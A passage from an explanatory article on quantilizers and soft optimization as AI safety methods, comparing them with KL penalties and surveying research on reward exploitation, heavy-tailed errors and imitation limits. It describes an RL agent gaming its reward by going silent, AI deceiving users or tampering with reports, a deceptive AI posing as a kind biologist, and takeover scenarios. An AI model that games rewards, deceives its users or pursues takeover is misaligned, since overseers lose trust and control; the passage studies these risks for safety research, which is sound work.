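4. Make V as large as possible, then read off the policy. In each state, an action's probability is its share of the time spent there.

Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. So in this model quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

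The algorithm requires a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, which designers rarely have for a real task. It also assumes that the harm in each state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Taylor's trading program breaks that assumption because the danger comes from a million trades taken together. Designers could satisfy the assumption by making each state a record of all trades so far, but the number of possible records doubles every minute.

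### Returning to the user between steps

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a way to quantilize repeatedly without giving the AI a long-term goal. She started from what she called the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not be expected, given the user's beliefs, to make things worse than if the user had carried on alone. She then sketched a protocol in which the user's policy serves as D, to show that a useful AI could satisfy the principle.

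The user works on a difficult task and regularly reports a timeline of the probability that they will have succeeded or failed by each future date without further help. The AI learns to predict what the user would do and then report. It quantilizes over what the user might do in the next short period, where U is the chance of success that the user reports at the end of that period. It then repeats the process from the new report.

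The AI could raise the reported chance of success by deceiving the user or tampering with the report. Kosoy counts any such corruption as a failure of the task. If the user correctly puts the chance of failing during the next stretch at ε, the user's own policy leads to corruption with probability at most ε. The probability that the AI causes corruption is then at most ε/φ, where φ is the fraction that it keeps.

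This is why the stretches have to be short. People want help with tasks they would probably fail at. If a user expects a 90% chance of eventually failing, the bound isn't useful for a plan that covers the whole task. But the same user may see only a 1% chance of failing in the next hour.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, worked through a similar case in a post about Kosoy's research. The AI draws five samples of what the user might do in the next hour and picks the one it expects to produce the best report. This can raise a 1% chance of disaster to at most 5%, and the rest of the time the AI probably does better than the user would have. The AI should take over only if the expected gain outweighs the added risk. At 5% per hour, the chance of disaster over 20 such hours would be 64%, compared with 18% for the user alone.

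In the comments, one reader accepted that quantilizing is safe when it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a person. But the reader argued that quantilizing at every step could produce an AI that pursues its own aims through human-looking actions. The same objection had come up under Kosoy's proposal, with the example of an AI that wants to turn off the stars and rates each small action by how much closer it brings that outcome. Kosoy replied that her AI never plans towards a distant goal, because in each stretch it aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that stretch. The critic agreed that this avoids the problem, but noted that it relies heavily on the user's estimates.

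The critic had argued that computers are so far ahead of people at chess that people may misjudge many of the moves both consider best. Kosoy answered that an AI using her protocol would still play much better than its user, by repeatedly finding positions that the user would recognize as good but would need luck to reach. It would be weaker than an unrestricted chess program. Misjudged chess moves might only produce pleasant surprises, but the protocol's safety depends on users correctly judging their own chance of imminent failure. If the true chance is ten times what the user reports, the limit on corruption is also ten times higher. Kosoy offered the protocol only as a proof of feasibility and thought that better strategies might exist. Byrnes wrote that he was not personally convinced by the quantilization picture.

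## Can a quantilizer be both useful and safe in practice?

Language models learn to predict human-written text, so they provide a base distribution D that is easy to sample from. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggested prompting a model with the statement that a good person wants to accomplish some task and that their plan follows. Keeping the best of many sampled plans would approximate a quantilizer.

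With a single sample, the system is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare under D. Engineers can prompt for an extremely capable person instead, but such a person can also do more damage. Jermyn's example is a biologist whose very useful technology also makes engineered pandemics more likely. The prompt also doesn't guarantee good intentions, since it fits someone who only believes they are good.

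Taking many samples adds another danger, because the best-scoring plans may come from imitating people so brilliant that they are unlikely to exist, or a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and kind biologist. Suppose one plan in 100,000 comes from imitating such an AI and always gets the top score. Taking the best of 1,000 samples instead of a single sample then raises the chance of choosing such a plan from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Jermyn was not sure how to avoid this.

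In a forum comment, Carey wrote that models like GPT-3, an early large language model, can be seen as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Any guarantee is therefore very weak, because conditioning on a prompt with probability p in human text can multiply the probability of a continuation by up to 1/p. Even if ordinary human writing is safe, the continuation of a one-in-a-billion prompt may not be, so designers would have to establish the safety of the prompted model separately.

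### What a thousand samples buy

Jermyn also thought that the method uses too much computing power for what it achieves. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples provides only about 10 bits of selection, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 options to about one. Getting 20 bits would take about a million samples. He expected that training larger models for longer would make better use of the computing power.

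If scores follow a normal distribution, the gains look like this, in standard deviations above the average score.

| N | Bits of selection | Best of N samples | Quantilizer with q = 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 3.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.86 | 4.95 |

Both methods obey the same cap on the probability of choosing any action a. Best-of-N sampling can choose a only if it is among the N samples, which has a probability of at most N·D(a). The quantilizer scores slightly higher under that cap, as Taylor's theorem implies. A better judge would not help much. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that if true quality is normally distributed, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or about 3.7 for 1,000 samples.

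A commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on imitation, when D really is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. They are not meant to make an imitator safer. The commenter was more worried that the training data might not be safe, and suggested that training a second model on the selected outputs could avoid having to sample many outputs each time. The reply is a fair answer to the objection that quantilizing makes a language model more dangerous, but it limits the method to tasks that people could already do with some luck.

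Another suggestion was to feed a model's own outputs back into its training, so that its imitation of a fairly good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but did not find it very comforting, because gradual improvement could still lead from the level of an average human to a very dangerous system.

Recent experiments show that even ten bits can be too many when the score is unreliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, had three small language models answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and used four reward models to pick among the answers. A reward model is a network trained to predict how good people will find a response. As N, the number of answers to pick from, rose from 1 to 1,024, accuracy improved at first and then typically fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

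A more cautious rule, which picks a sample at random with probability proportional to its score, avoided the fall but soon stopped improving. Hsu and colleagues did better by adjusting the level of caution for each question, based on how the highest scores were distributed. This suggests that a quantilizer with one fixed q would be too cautious on some questions and not cautious enough on others. However, their method estimates risk from the scores themselves, so it doesn't protect against a rare harm that the scores don't reflect.

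### Is a KL penalty the same thing?

Developers commonly improve language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Training usually includes a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model. Some forum writers have called training with this penalty a more elegant form of quantilization. They say the field adopted it by accident, because models trained without the penalty produced gibberish.

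The two methods are similar in that both reweight responses according to their utility U. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(U/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer multiplies probabilities by 1/q above a cut-off and by 0 below it. Its multiplier therefore never exceeds 1/q, whereas e^(U/β) grows without limit as U rises.

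Suppose an action has probability 10⁻⁹ under D and a hidden cost of 10⁹, so that it adds 1 to the expected cost. A policy raises its probability to 10⁻³ and slightly lowers everything else. The KL divergence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

0.001 × ln(10⁶) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.013.

The change adds very little to the penalty, but it raises the expected cost to a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the expected cost to at most 10. A quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q), so one with a divergence of only 0.013 nats would have q ≈ 0.987 and could increase the expected cost by at most 1.3%.

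Rényi divergences are a family of measures that lie between these two kinds of limit. They give large probability ratios more weight as a parameter called the order increases. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer limits. The change in probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ measures 0.013 at order 1, 6.9 at order 2 and 13.8 at infinite order.

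*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under a limit of any finite order α above 1. The policy drops every response whose score U is below some threshold t and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by a factor proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)). As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the multipliers for the remaining responses become equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

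A KL penalty also caps how much any probability can rise if the score U is bounded. When U lies between 0 and 1, the increase is at most a factor of e^(1/β). For β = 0.1 that is about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how badly a KL penalty can fail. They treated U as the true value plus an error, which is the same as C except that it can be negative. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

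If scores under the original model have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average. Suppose the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the policy increases a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. A larger t gives the same gain with an even smaller divergence. If the original probability is instead e^(−t), the tail is not heavy, and the divergence stays near 10 nats however large t is.

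When only the error has a heavy tail, the extra score can come almost entirely from error, leaving the true value no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. When the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit.

They also proved a result for sampling from D conditional on U exceeding a threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. If the error in U is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to D's average, because the selected actions pass the threshold through large errors rather than high true value. A quantilizer with a very small q may therefore do no better than imitation, even if it causes no harm.

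Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the score is noisy for actions of middling value and exact for all others. The error averages zero at every true value, but the highest scores still go to middling actions because only those can have large errors.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile.

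These results make the worst case look unlikely for those two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Kwa and colleagues noted that training might not find the low-divergence policies in their proof. They concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

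Zhang and colleagues tested stricter limits than a KL penalty on a small language model. They artificially made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, and used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With a KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed as training continued. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept it in better agreement with the proxy reward. They also proved that under a Rényi limit, or with best-of-N sampling, a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards can't grow without bound. The theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

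### An imitator is not the person it imitates

All these limits compare an agent with D, but engineers usually have only a model of the people they trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can stay close to such a model and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite KL divergence from the person.

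A careful imitator has to make errors of this kind. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts behaviour that maximizes reward. If describing the switch takes 20 more bits, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. Their relative weights stay the same until the event, because they make the same predictions up to then. The agent can wait for the event and then follow the reward-maximizing policy, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

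This penalty does not depend on how safe the people are or how long the agent maximizes afterward. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this reduction is extremely slow.

A quantilizer has the same problem in a milder form, since it too can do things that the person never would. If the imitator gives the dangerous policy one chance in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 follows it at most one time in 10,000. That quantilizer's KL divergence from the imitator is 4.6 nats, and an agent constrained only by a KL limit of that size could follow the dangerous policy about 38% of the time.

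Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitator in their experiment. An agent trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Its KL divergence could total at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and each one earned a neutral 0.5. These agents also removed blank lines to fit more replies into the conversation. They used most of their allowance early on, after which further silence used little of it because Mixtral gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. The agents with 10 nats had too small an allowance to remove the blank lines or guarantee empty replies, but they still used almost all of it to move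 towards silence, with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agents' behaviour had probably moved further from that of people than from that of Mixtral. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that its imitator had failed to rule out, although the theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. The result also fits an argument made in a reply to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, that the penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly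 restrains long-term plans.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time.

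If the set contains a correct model, no action is more likely under this imitator than under the person. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the person, and the same would be true of a quantilizer's cap. Requests for help become rare over time. The ideal version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no good approximation. They also expected the method to allow only moderately superhuman performance.

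### Developers are dropping the penalty

Some developers now train without even the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Nathan Lambert says that developers of reasoning models often dropped it so the models could learn more. The developers of the open model GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference model. Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe in their system, TMax, but also lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero.

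Lambert suggests this may be less reckless than it sounds, because many of these systems learn from rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, and these are much harder to exploit than a reward model. Reinforcement learning also tends to find solutions fairly close to the original model even without a penalty, but this tendency doesn't cap how likely rare actions can become. Newer training recipes instead limit how far a model drifts from the version that generated its latest training samples, mainly to keep training stable, but many small steps can still add up to a large change.

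### Deriving q from the evidence

A quantilizer's designers are similarly tempted to lower q for better results. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) tries to determine how much to optimize from evidence about the score. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions instead of a single U. Designers test how well this distribution predicts the true value of ordinary policies, and obtain an upper limit B on its average error for those policies.

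1. For a new distribution over policies, define q as one divided by the largest factor by which it raises any policy's probability.
2. By the same argument as Taylor's, the average error under the new distribution is at most B/q, once a constant has been added to the error measure to keep it from going negative.
3. Collect every utility function that is consistent with this limit.
4. Choose the distribution over policies with the highest expected value under the worst of those functions.

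Optimizing harder means lowering q, which allows more utility functions and makes the worst case worse. The best q balances harder optimization against this worse worst case. Gillen noted that Taylor had already derived q from a limit on the average distance between U and the true value, and that under this limit the best policy is always a quantilizer. Under Gillen's own error measure, the best policy sometimes also avoids the highest scores, where the estimates are too noisy.

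A commenter predicted that people would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization. Gillen hoped that a q derived from theory would be less tempting to change than one set by hand. But the limit B can be hard to establish for rare disasters. If designers check 10,000 ordinary plans and find no disaster, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could still have up to a 3% chance of causing a disaster. Gillen demonstrated his method only on invented data and had no fast way to apply it to language models.

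### Choosing safety explicitly

Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project drops the utility function. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) describes agents that instead pursue aspirations, which are goals in the form of constraints. An aspiration might be that a spacecraft's expected position in a week is a certain point, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km. The agent works out which actions would still let it meet the aspiration, rates them by general safety criteria such as how much they would change the world, and picks at random among those that seem fairly safe. It then updates the aspiration and repeats these steps.

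One commenter on the project argued that maximization was never the real problem, because an AI designed to make only a few trillion paperclips may still find that eliminating humanity is the surest way to avoid interruption. The commenter thought people had recognized quantilization as a dead end for essentially this reason.

Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and said that a system should reject tasks that would interfere with other people's foreseeable goals. He presented aspirations as one possible part of a safe design, not a complete plan. He also objected to quantilization because choosing among whole policies may take too much computation, and because unsafe ways of reaching a goal may be too common for a random choice to avoid. Since a modest goal can be met in many ways, he would rather select a safe one deliberately.

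The paperclip argument and Heitzig's second objection are strongest against an agent that picks at random from all the plans that would work. If D comes from people, plans to eliminate humanity should be extremely rare in it, and the 1/q bound keeps them rare at moderate values of q. Explicit criteria could help where D is poor or the task is too hard for people. But they protect only against the dangers they cover, while a quantilizer with a safe D also limits harms nobody thought to list. In spring 2024, SatisfIA was still testing its designs in simple simulated environments and had no clear conclusions.
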